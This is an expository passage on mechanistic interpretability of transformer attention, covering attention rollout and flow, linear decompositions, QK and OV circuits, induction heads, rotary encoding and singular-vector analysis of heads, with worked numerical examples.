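The norm of a contribution still measures what comes from a position, and the vector at that position soon includes information from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues estimated the extent of this mixing in BERT by measuring how strongly the vector at each position responds to a small change in each input token. The token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total response after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. After the last layer, some other token had a larger share at 30% of positions.

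Even so, a linear map could recover the original token from 93% of the last-layer vectors, so it isn't wrong to label a position with its word.

To account for the mixing, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. The simpler one, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer to get one table of weights *W*. It then accounts for the residual stream by assuming that half of each position's new vector comes from its old vector and half from attention. Multiplying the resulting tables gives the share of each input token after *L* layers:

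$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Consider a model with two layers and three tokens. In layer 1, token 2 attends only to token 1, and the other tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, token 3 attends only to token 2, and the others again attend to themselves. The tables are

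$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row of $A_2 A_1$ is half of the second row of $A_1$ plus half of the third, or (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Token 3 never attends to token 1, but rollout attributes a quarter of token 3's final vector to token 1 because token 3 attends to token 2, which had already attended to token 1.

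The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from each input token to the final position. In this example, the maximum is 0.5 for each of the three tokens. These maximums add up to 1.5 because each is calculated separately. Attention flow therefore tends to highlight a group of tokens without distinguishing much between them.

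Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared these effects with each method's ranking of the tokens. The table shows the average rank correlations for 2,000 sentences.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
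|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow clearly beat the raw weights. But the raw weights of the first layer, where the vectors have not yet mixed, did almost as well as either. All three methods did poorly on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained here to judge sentiment. Their last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

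Rollout's assumptions help explain these failures. It leaves out the value vectors, so in the two-layer example token 1 would still receive a share of one quarter if the layer-2 head's value vector for position 2 were zero. It also leaves out the MLPs and fixes the residual stream's share at one half in every layer. All its entries are positive, so it cannot show one token counteracting another. It also gives the same map whatever output the user wants to explain. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses the last problem by combining relevance scores with gradients, which gives a separate map for each possible output.

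Attention sinks make rollout even less reliable. Suppose every layer of a causal model places an average of 80% of its attention on the first token. In each layer, rollout then moves 40% of the remaining share to that token. After ten layers, rollout assigns the first token 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%, of the total, although that token may have contributed almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema worked without a causal mask and warned that both their methods would be biased towards early tokens in models with one. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout only to summarise the attention tables and does not claim that it tracks the model's vectors.

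### Writing the whole output as a sum

A more exact approach keeps the value vectors and follows the additions that the model performs. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, split BERT's vector for a token *t* into four terms:

$$e_t = i_t + h_t + f_t + c_t$$

Here $i_t$ comes from the input embedding, $h_t$ from all the attention heads, $f_t$ from all the MLPs, and $c_t$ from the model's constant offsets. Every term also passes through all of BERT's later normalisations. Mickus and colleagues handle this by fixing the attention weights and scaling factors at their values for the given input. The four terms then add up to the actual vector with an error of at most 0.0000001.

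They measured the share of each term, for example $h_t$, as

$$\mu(e_t, h_t) = \frac{e_t \cdot h_t}{\|e_t\|^2}$$

This measure takes direction into account, unlike a norm, and the four shares add up to 1. The heads' average share was at most 0.3 in every layer, while the MLPs' was at least 0.4 in most layers. In the final vector, the input embedding had a share of only 0.045, while the constant offsets, which come from the model's weights and not from the text, had up to 0.23. The measure somewhat favours the MLPs because each one follows the attention sublayer in its layer, so its output passes through fewer normalisations. Even so, an explanation of BERT based only on attention leaves out a large part of what the model computes.

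The small error shows that the algebra is right, but it doesn't test whether the shares predict the effect of removing a component. The terms are also not independent, since the scaling factors depend on everything that came before. The split assigns the output to types of component, not to input words. The heads' term is a weighted sum of the vectors in each layer, which are already mixtures, and tracing these back to the input means going through the MLPs. Mickus and colleagues replaced each MLP with the best-fitting linear map, but this left 30% to 60% of the variation in its output unexplained.

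*Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) treats a transformer whose MLPs use ReLU as a linear model on a single input, so it does not need one linear map that fits all inputs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so for a given input it multiplies each number by 1 or 0. When these factors, the attention weights and the scaling in the normalisations are held fixed, the only remaining operations are multiplication by constants and addition. The output is then a sum of one contribution from each input token plus a constant.

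An MLP unit might compute ReLU(2*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* come from two different words. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the unit outputs 5, to which the first word contributes 6 and the second −1. Removing the first word sets *a* to 0 and switches the unit off, so the output falls by 5, not 6. The contributions account exactly for the output on this input, but they only approximate the effect of changing the input, and the approximation gets worse as more units switch on or off.

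Yang and colleagues tested the method on sentiment classification and machine translation and report that its explanations were competitive with those of other methods in fidelity and speed. The on-off description does not apply exactly to BERT and GPT-2, which use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU.

A decomposition that holds the attention weights fixed also misses a word's influence on those weights. For example, a word may affect the output only by changing a query, so that a head attends to one name instead of another. Because the head copies nothing from that word, the decomposition attributes the whole effect to the name.

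## Splitting a head into where it looks and what it copies

A word can affect a head's output by changing the attention weights or by supplying information for the head to copy. Elhage and colleagues separate these effects algebraically, using the QK matrix for where the head attends and the OV matrix for what it writes. Both matrices are fixed after training, so they describe the head's behaviour on every input, unlike an attention pattern, which is specific to one input.

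### The QK and OV matrices

Let *X* be the table of residual stream vectors, with a row for each position, and let *A* be the head's attention pattern. The head computes the values $XW_V$, mixes them across positions according to *A*, and multiplies the result by $W_O$. The grouping of matrix products makes no difference, so the two weight matrices can merge into one:

$$H(X) = A\,(X W_V)\,W_O = A\,X\,W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

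*A* multiplies *X* from the left, so it mixes positions and treats all entries of a vector alike. The OV matrix multiplies *X* from the right, so it transforms each vector separately and in the same way at every position. The scores also depend on a single product:

$$S = \frac{X\,W_{QK}\,X^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$$

Applying the causal mask and the softmax to each row of *S* gives *A*. (Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so the same products appear in reverse order in their paper.)

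For the three-token head worked by hand earlier, the two matrices are

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The QK matrix has one nonzero entry, in row 1, column 2, so the score is twice the first coordinate at the query position times the second coordinate at the key position. When the third token attends to the second, this gives 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, as before. The rest of the head is the OV matrix, which moves the first coordinate of whatever the head attends to into the second coordinate at the query position.

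Both matrices have rank 1 because the head dimension is 1. In the original transformer, the rank is at most 64.

Many different query and key matrices give the same QK matrix. For example, applying the same rotation to all queries and keys leaves every score unchanged, as does the rescaling that AttentionViz uses. Elhage and colleagues therefore see little sense in interpreting single entries of a query or key, which BertViz's neuron view displays. An entry may stand out only because of the coordinates training happened to produce.

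### Freezing the pattern

Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two matrices separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running an attention-only model (a transformer without MLPs) on a text, recording every attention pattern, and then running the model again with the recorded patterns in place of newly computed ones. In the second run, the model only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds, so its logits are a linear function of the tokens.

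A frozen attention pattern misses how changes in the input change the pattern, as the hand-worked head shows. If the second token's vector doubles from (0, 1) to (0, 2), its value is still 0. With the recorded pattern, the head therefore writes the same 0.43 at the third position. In the real head, the third token's score for the second token rises from 2 to 4, and the weight rises from 0.79 to 0.96. The first and third tokens get less weight, so the output falls to 0.07. This error comes only from the softmax, so the frozen model is exact for any text that produces the same patterns.

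### Paths through a one-layer model

In an attention-only model with one layer, one can follow the linear steps all the way from the input tokens to the logits. Let *t* be a table with a row for each position, containing a 1 in the column of that position's token and 0 elsewhere. With the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding $W_U$, and leaving normalisation aside, the logits are

$$T = t\,W_E W_U + \sum_{h} A^h\, t\, W_E W_{OV}^h W_U$$

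Each term is a path through the model. The first goes directly from embedding to unembedding. It depends only on the current token, so it can only model pairs of adjacent tokens, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Every other term passes through one head.

Each head has two matrices with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The expanded OV matrix, $W_E W_{OV} W_U$, shows how attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token. The expanded QK matrix, $W_E W_{QK} W_E^\top$, shows how strongly each token attends to every token, apart from the effect of position.

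Together, the tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. One of their models learned that if "Israel" occurs earlier and the current token is "K", the next token is likely to be "nes", as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Other skip-trigrams reflect how the vocabulary splits words. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to the complete name and raise the logit of "alph".

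The split into two tables also causes systematic mistakes. An earlier token's effect on a possible next token is the attention weight times an OV entry, and that entry doesn't depend on the current token. The phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" show the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the OV entries for "keep" are 3 for "mind" and 2 for "bay", and that the attention weights are as follows.

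| Current word | Weight on "keep" | Added to logit of "mind" | Added to logit of "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| at | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The head helps with both phrases but also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Changing the weights scales a whole row, so no choice of weights would favour both "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". The direct path could make "mind" less likely after "at", but it would do so whether or not "keep" came earlier. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors and thought accepting them was probably a good trade for the model.

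Their description of a one-layer model as a combination of bigrams and skip-trigrams is an approximation because, as they note, each attention weight depends on all the tokens the head could attend to. Suppose a text begins with *a* or *b*, continues with *c* or *d*, and then has a colon. The next token is 1 after *ac* and *bd*, and 0 after *ad* and *bc*. Independent skip-trigrams can't solve this task, because each earlier token would add a fixed amount to the difference between the logits of 1 and 0. The amounts for *ac* and *bd* together would have to add up to a positive number, and those for *ad* and *bc* to a negative one, but both sums contain the same four amounts.

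Two heads can solve it. If *b* is present, the first head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the second token and promotes 1 for *c* or 0 for *d*. The second head does the same with *a* in place of *b* and promotes the opposite answers. In each head, one token affects the output by drawing attention away from another, which the OV table alone would not show.

Scores in different rows of the QK table aren't comparable, because only differences within a row affect the softmax. A head may also have a near-zero entry for a useful skip-trigram because another head already implements it.

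### Testing whether a head copies

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each expanded table has 2.5 billion entries. The low rank makes the tables manageable for a computer, since 6.4 million numbers are enough to reconstruct one of rank 64, but people still need a summary. Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries and found that most heads in their one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit. They looked for a single number that would detect copying.

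The test for copying uses eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For an expanded OV matrix, an eigenvector is a combination of tokens, such as all plural words or a contrast between plural and singular words. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. A copying head should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas in a random matrix positive and negative ones are equally common. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which agreed with the result of inspecting the largest matrix entries.

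Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & 3\\ -2 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

in which rows stand for attended tokens and columns for next tokens. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the second token lowers its own logit by 1. Positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average, because they add up to the same total as the diagonal entries, which show each token's effect on itself. Here the diagonal adds up to 3 because the first token's 4 outweighs the second token's −1.

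It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, some heads copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. These heads pass on information about a word without promoting the word itself. A matrix's singular vectors, the directions on which it acts most strongly, give a compact view of everything it does.

### How heads build on one another

A model with two attention layers can do more because heads in the second layer read what the first layer wrote. Suppose the first layer has only one head, which adds $a_i$ to the stream at position *i*. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score of a second-layer head is then a sum of four terms:

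$$(x_i + a_i)\,W_{QK}\,(x_j + a_j)^\top = x_i W_{QK} x_j^\top + a_i W_{QK} x_j^\top + x_i W_{QK} a_j^\top + a_i W_{QK} a_j^\top$$

The first term would exist even without the first layer. In the second, the earlier head has changed the query, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition. In the third, it has changed the key (K-composition), and in the last, it has changed both. With 12 heads in the first layer, the query and the key each have 13 possible sources, so a single score has 169 terms.

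The earlier head can also change the values. This is V-composition, and with both patterns frozen it adds the term

$$A^{(2)} A^{(1)}\, X\, W_{OV}^{(1)} W_{OV}^{(2)}$$

The term for two composed heads has the same form as a single head, so Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Its pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends to the token two back. Attention rollout also multiplies patterns, but without the OV matrices.

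Two layers of 12 heads have 144 virtual heads. To find out whether they matter, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model several times with its attention patterns frozen. First they saved each head's output without adding it to the stream, which left only the direct path. In the next run, they added the saved outputs in place of the new ones. Each saved output came from a head that had read only the embeddings, so this run included individual heads but no virtual ones. Any remaining difference in loss from the full model would come from the virtual heads, and in this model it was small.

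Composition through queries and keys doesn't show up in that experiment because the patterns are frozen. Elhage and colleagues measured it from the weights. For K-composition, the measure is

$$\frac{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\,(W_{OV}^{(1)})^\top\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\|_F\;\|W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ratio is high when the second head's keys depend on directions that the first head writes to. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices and found K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, with nothing else of note. The first-layer head mostly attended to the previous token.

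They later found an error in the code for this measure. This result holds in the corrected figures, but there is more composition elsewhere, including in two second-layer heads that also rely on a head attending to the last several tokens. The model, which they had chosen for its simplicity, was therefore more complex than they had thought.

### An induction head step by step

The second-layer heads are induction heads, which use K-composition to find the right token. For example, given the text "blue moon rises blue" with a marker at the start, a model that uses the context should predict "moon".

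Suppose the residual stream has separate dimensions for the token at a position and for the token before it. At first, only the current-token dimensions contain anything. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one position back, and its OV matrix copies the identity of the token there into the previous-token dimensions. In "blue moon", the stream at "moon" now records that "blue" came before it.

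The induction head in the second layer computes each position's query from the token at that position and its key from the token before it. The head's QK matrix gives a score of 5 if the query and key tokens match and 0 if they don't. The table shows what happens when the last "blue" is the query position.

| Position | Token | Recorded preceding token | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | start marker | 0 | 0.007 |
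| 2 | blue | start marker | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | moon | blue | 5 | 0.97 |
| 4 | rises | moon | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | blue | rises | 0 | 0.007 |

The head attends almost entirely to "moon", although its query contains only "blue" and the score didn't depend on anything about "moon". Its OV matrix then copies the attended token, raising the logit of "moon". The same matrices work for any repeated token, including one that has never followed "blue" in the training data. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the start marker and do nothing, so the marker serves as an attention sink.

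Elhage and colleagues tested this account in two ways. They ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. They also applied the eigenvalue test to the weights. An induction head needs both a copying OV matrix and a K-composition term that gives high scores to identical tokens. Both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues in all the heads they had identified as induction heads. They had chosen these heads partly for their strong K-composition, but K-composition can be strong with negative eigenvalues too.

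The attention patterns show only part of this mechanism. An induction head's pattern shows which token it copies, and for a fair number of tokens this explains the prediction. But the previous-token head looks like a simple positional head, and its pattern does not show that another head depends on it. Gradients could also miss this dependence. Once the induction head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to the key barely alters the weight, so gradients assign little importance to the token before it.

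### Induction heads in larger models

A two-layer model without MLPs is much simpler than a practical language model. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for induction heads in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They identified these heads by how each head attends and copies on repeated random tokens, because the weight matrices of large models are hard to analyse.

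They suspected that such heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the use of earlier text to predict later text better. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A loss lower by 0.4 means the model assigns the correct token about 1.5 times the probability, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models showed no abrupt rise and formed no induction heads.

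Two things that appear together may have a common cause, such as a general ability to compose layers, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. In each head they replaced the key with a mixture of the current and previous keys:

$$k_j \;\to\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

The head learns the number α, and σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. A head can then match the preceding token without relying on an earlier layer. As predicted, one-layer models now showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it sooner. This is good evidence that one-layer models hadn't shown it before because they lacked access to the preceding token, although other heads that need this token would benefit too.

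The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not have results from this test for their full-scale models. They summarised the strength of their evidence as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
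| Contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also gives examples of more abstract behaviour in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head attended to the matching word in an earlier translation of the same sentence. Another was tested on lines of word pairs, such as a month and an animal, each labelled with a number for the type of pair. On average, it placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads met the definition of an induction head on random tokens. This makes a broader role for induction heads plausible, but we can't tell from a few selected examples how much of in-context learning they explain.

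Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran the missing ablations on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured few-shot accuracy, where a model sees ten examples of a task, such as pairs of inputs and outputs, and must answer an eleventh. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over correct prompts for a task and inserted the average into a prompt with shuffled answers. They scored each head by how much its average raised the probability of the correct answer.

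Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in seven of the models none did. But the two scores were correlated, so removing the top induction heads also removed some function-vector heads, which represent the task. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

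On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, however, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference was smaller in larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast between the two measures in three other models, including one that runs some of its layers repeatedly.

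Induction heads therefore help larger models predict later tokens, but the claim that they drive most in-context learning does not extend to few-shot tasks. They may still matter for how models develop the ability to do few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and that no heads changed in the opposite direction.

The same behaviour can also come from different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second kind of induction head in GPT-2, a model that adds position vectors to the residual stream. In this kind, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position to the query position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This is Q-composition, so measuring only K-composition would miss it.

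### What the algebra omits or complicates

Layer normalisation merges into the neighbouring weights except for a scaling factor that depends on the input. This factor is the same for every path through that normalisation, so those paths can be compared safely. Paths that pass through different layers, such as a single head and a virtual head, are harder to compare.

Biases, the constants that many models add to queries, keys and values, are easier to handle. With biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$, a score before scaling becomes

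$$(q_i + b_Q)\cdot(k_j + b_K) = q_i \cdot k_j + b_Q \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot b_K + b_Q \cdot b_K$$

The last two terms are the same for every key position, so they cancel out in the softmax. The second term raises the attention scores of some keys for every query. A bias on the values adds the same vector to every output because the attention weights add up to 1.

The largest omission is the MLPs, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Because MLPs are nonlinear, the expansion into paths cannot continue through them. One can still calculate how attending to a token changes the input to an MLP in the same layer, but not how the MLP's output depends on each token separately. In a deep model, heads also compute their queries, keys and values partly from MLP outputs, which token tables leave out. Elhage and colleagues concluded that their method alone could explain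 less than a third of a large model's parameters. One response is to label the tables' rows and columns with features instead of tokens.

Rotary position encoding makes the QK matrix depend on distance. The method splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give the resulting score. If $R^m$ is the rotation for position *m*, the score before scaling is

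$$(R^i q_i^\top)^\top (R^j k_j^\top) = q_i\,R^{\,j-i}\,k_j^\top = x_i\,\bigl(W_Q R^{\,j-i} W_K^\top\bigr)\,x_j^\top$$

because rotating back by *i* steps and forward by *j* leaves a rotation by *j* − *i*. The expression in brackets takes the place of the single QK matrix, so the head has a different QK matrix for each distance.

A head with one pair of entries can use this rotation to attend to the previous token, whatever the words are. Let the rotation be 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, let every key be (1, 0), and let every query be (0.54, −0.84), which is the key turned back by 1 radian. The score for a token *r* places back is then cos(*r* − 1). It is 0.54 for the current token, 1 for the previous one, 0.54 for the one before that and −0.42 for the next. If the queries and keys are long enough to multiply these scores by 10, the previous token gets about 100 times the weight of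 either token beside it. But the scores nearly repeat after six tokens, so in a long text the head needs longer vectors or additional pairs that rotate at other speeds.

Barbero and colleagues found previous-token heads in Gemma 7B that work much like this, but most heads in that model relied on the slowest rotations. By default, the slowest pairs turn by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, or 0.1 radian over a thousand tokens. For these pairs the QK matrix hardly changes with distance, which suits matching by content. Rotary encoding also gives individual entries of queries and keys a meaning they lack in models without it, because each entry belongs to a pair with a known speed.

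Some models rotate only part of each query and key. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the score is then the sum of a part that depends on distance and a part that doesn't, so the second part still has one fixed QK matrix. Standard rotary encoding doesn't rotate the values, so the OV matrix doesn't depend on distance. *RoVE* (2026) proposes rotating the values too, which would make the OV matrix depend on distance.

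Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. Rotary encoding is the most common choice for these models too, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026). Each head still has its own query and output matrices, so one can compute its QK and OV matrices as before:

$$W_{QK}^h = W_Q^h\,(W_K^g)^\top, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_V^g\,W_O^h$$

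where *g* is the head's group. The heads of a group can attend to different tokens and write in different directions, but they read the same information from each token they attend to. Similar QK or OV matrices within a group are therefore weaker evidence that heads have learned the same function than they would be for heads with separate weights.

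## Finding the directions a head uses from its weights

Tables labelled with tokens work well for a head that reads little besides embeddings. A head in layer 20 reads vectors that many earlier components have changed, so its matrices need a different description. Singular value decomposition describes them using only the weights, by finding the directions in the residual stream that the head reads and writes, and the strength of each.

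### Splitting the QK matrix into pairs of directions

Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 matrices, usually in many different ways. Singular value decomposition (SVD) selects a sum in which all the directions on one side are at right angles to each other, and likewise on the other side. For a QK matrix of rank *r*, it gives

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{m=1}^{r} \sigma_m\, u_m v_m^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{m=1}^{r} (x_i \cdot u_m)\,\sigma_m\,(v_m \cdot x_j)$$

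The vectors $u_m$ and $v_m$ have length 1 and are called singular vectors. The positive number $\sigma_m$ is their singular value, and the terms are in order of decreasing singular value. Each term of the score pairs a query-side direction $u_m$ with a key-side direction $v_m$, and is large when the vector at the query position extends far along $u_m$ and the vector at the key position extends far along $v_m$.

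The head we worked through by hand has only one term, with *u* = (1, 0), *v* = (0, 1) and σ = 2. For the third token attending to the second, this term gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, as before. Each head's QK matrix in GPT-2 small is 768 by 768 but has a rank of at most 64, so 64 terms are enough to describe all of its nearly 590,000 entries.

Because SVD works on the QK matrix, the directions it finds don't depend on the arbitrary coordinates of queries and keys. Their signs are still arbitrary, because reversing both $u_m$ and $v_m$ gives the same term. If two singular values are equal, many other pairs of directions also give the same QK matrix.

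### Reading the directions

The OV matrix splits in the same way. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, describes the parts of each term as a direction the head reads from, a direction it writes to and the strength of the connection. With the OV matrix's own singular vectors, the head's output is

$$a_i = \sum_{m} \sigma_m \Bigl(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j \cdot u_m\Bigr)\, v_m^\top$$

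A writing direction can be interpreted by multiplying it by the unembedding, which shows how much it raises or lowers each vocabulary token's logit. Suppose it raises "she" and "her" the most and lowers "he" and "his" the most. The head then promotes feminine pronouns when it reads a positive amount along the matching $u_m$, and masculine ones when it reads a negative amount. Both ends of the list of tokens, ranked by logit change, matter because the direction's sign is arbitrary. A direction that only later heads use may produce a list of unrelated tokens, so an unreadable list doesn't mean the direction is useless.

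One can compare a head's reading directions and QK matrix with the token embeddings, but only early layers receive vectors close to those embeddings. In *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, McCormick tried a simpler version on BERT, without SVD. He multiplied a word's embedding by a head's QK matrix and searched the vocabulary for the embeddings closest to the result. For one first-layer head, "drive" gave "disk" and "flash", and "watch" gave "wrist" and "night", so the head may match a word with others that settle its meaning. But for "couch", the same head gave "truck", "sea" and "tanks". McCormick picked the interesting examples by skimming, so they don't show how many heads can be interpreted this way.

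Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, inserted 800 words into 150 questions and measured how far each word shifted a model's answers from the average. Words that shifted the answers more, such as the names of famous people, also extended further along the reading directions of OV matrices, so heads copy more from them. This fits the earlier finding that rare words have longer value vectors in BERT.

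### A head that avoids its own token

In GPT-2 small, head L1H5 (head 5 of layer 1, counting from 0) attends to words of the same category. "Cat" attends to "dog", and "red" attends to "green" and "blue", but a word does not attend to itself or its other copies. If the text has no other word of the category, the head attends to the start marker.

Replacing the outputs of earlier components with their averages shows that this behaviour depends on the token embeddings and the first MLP, and that the position vectors and the first attention layer barely matter. One can therefore compute the vector that L1H5 reads for each vocabulary token, and from these vectors the score for every pair of tokens. For "red", the highest-scoring tokens are forms of "green", "blue", "yellow" and "white".

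The explanation uses eigenvalues instead of singular values. A QK matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, and the antisymmetric part always contributes zero to a token's score for itself. In L1H5, the symmetric part reproduces the behaviour on its own. With eigenvectors $p_m$ of length 1 and eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, it gives

$$W_{\text{sym}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^\top\bigr), \qquad x\,W_{\text{sym}}\,y^\top = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(x \cdot p_m)(y \cdot p_m)$$

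When *x* and *y* are the same vector, each term is an eigenvalue times a square, so positive eigenvalues raise the score and negative ones lower it. In an SVD of the symmetric part, a negative eigenvalue appears as a pair of singular vectors that point in opposite directions.

An invented example shows how this separates "similar" from "identical". The first coordinate represents being an animal, the second being a dog and the third being a cat. "Dog" is (2, 1, 0), "cat" is (2, 0, 1) and "red" is (0, 0, 0). The eigenvalues are 1, −3 and −3.

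| Negative eigenvalues | Score of "dog" for "cat" | For "dog" | For "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Set to 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiplied by −0.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 0 |

The shared category raises the score for both animals, but only an identical word also matches along a negative direction. The same changes to the eigenvalues of L1H5 had the same effect on its table of scores. Each token's score with itself rose progressively, and the categories stayed intact.

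Other heads have negative eigenvalues too. If the query and key weights of a 64-dimensional head span 128 independent directions, as they almost always will, the symmetric part has exactly 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. In L1H5, importantly, the features distinguishing a word from others in its category lie along the negative directions. The test changed only the computed table, not the running model, so it doesn't show how avoiding identical words affects GPT-2's predictions.

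### Few terms account for a score

L1H5 is a single early head with an unusually regular pattern. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) tested whether singular vectors are useful more generally by studying GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. In this task, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". They found that the information one head writes for another to use very often lies along only a few of the receiving head's singular vectors. They called this sparse attention decomposition.

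Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied how this develops during training. Since only differences between scores affect the softmax, they decomposed the score of a key position minus the average score of the other *n* − 1 positions:

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j' \ne j} s_{ij'}$$

The subtraction can change which term looks important. Suppose one term has a singular value of 3, a query-side projection of 2 and a key-side projection of 5 for every token. It adds 30 to every score (before scaling), so it has no effect on the attention weights. A second term has a singular value of 0.5, a query-side projection of 4, and a key-side projection of 3 for one token and 0 for the rest. It adds 6 to that token's score alone, which makes the head attend to that token.

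One study followed 12 heads of Pythia-160M through training, using one prompt from the indirect-object task and heads and token pairs that an earlier study had identified as important. Early in training, many of the 64 terms contributed to the relative score. By the end, a few terms dominated in many of the heads, but not all. The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values, so inspecting only the top singular vectors would have missed them.

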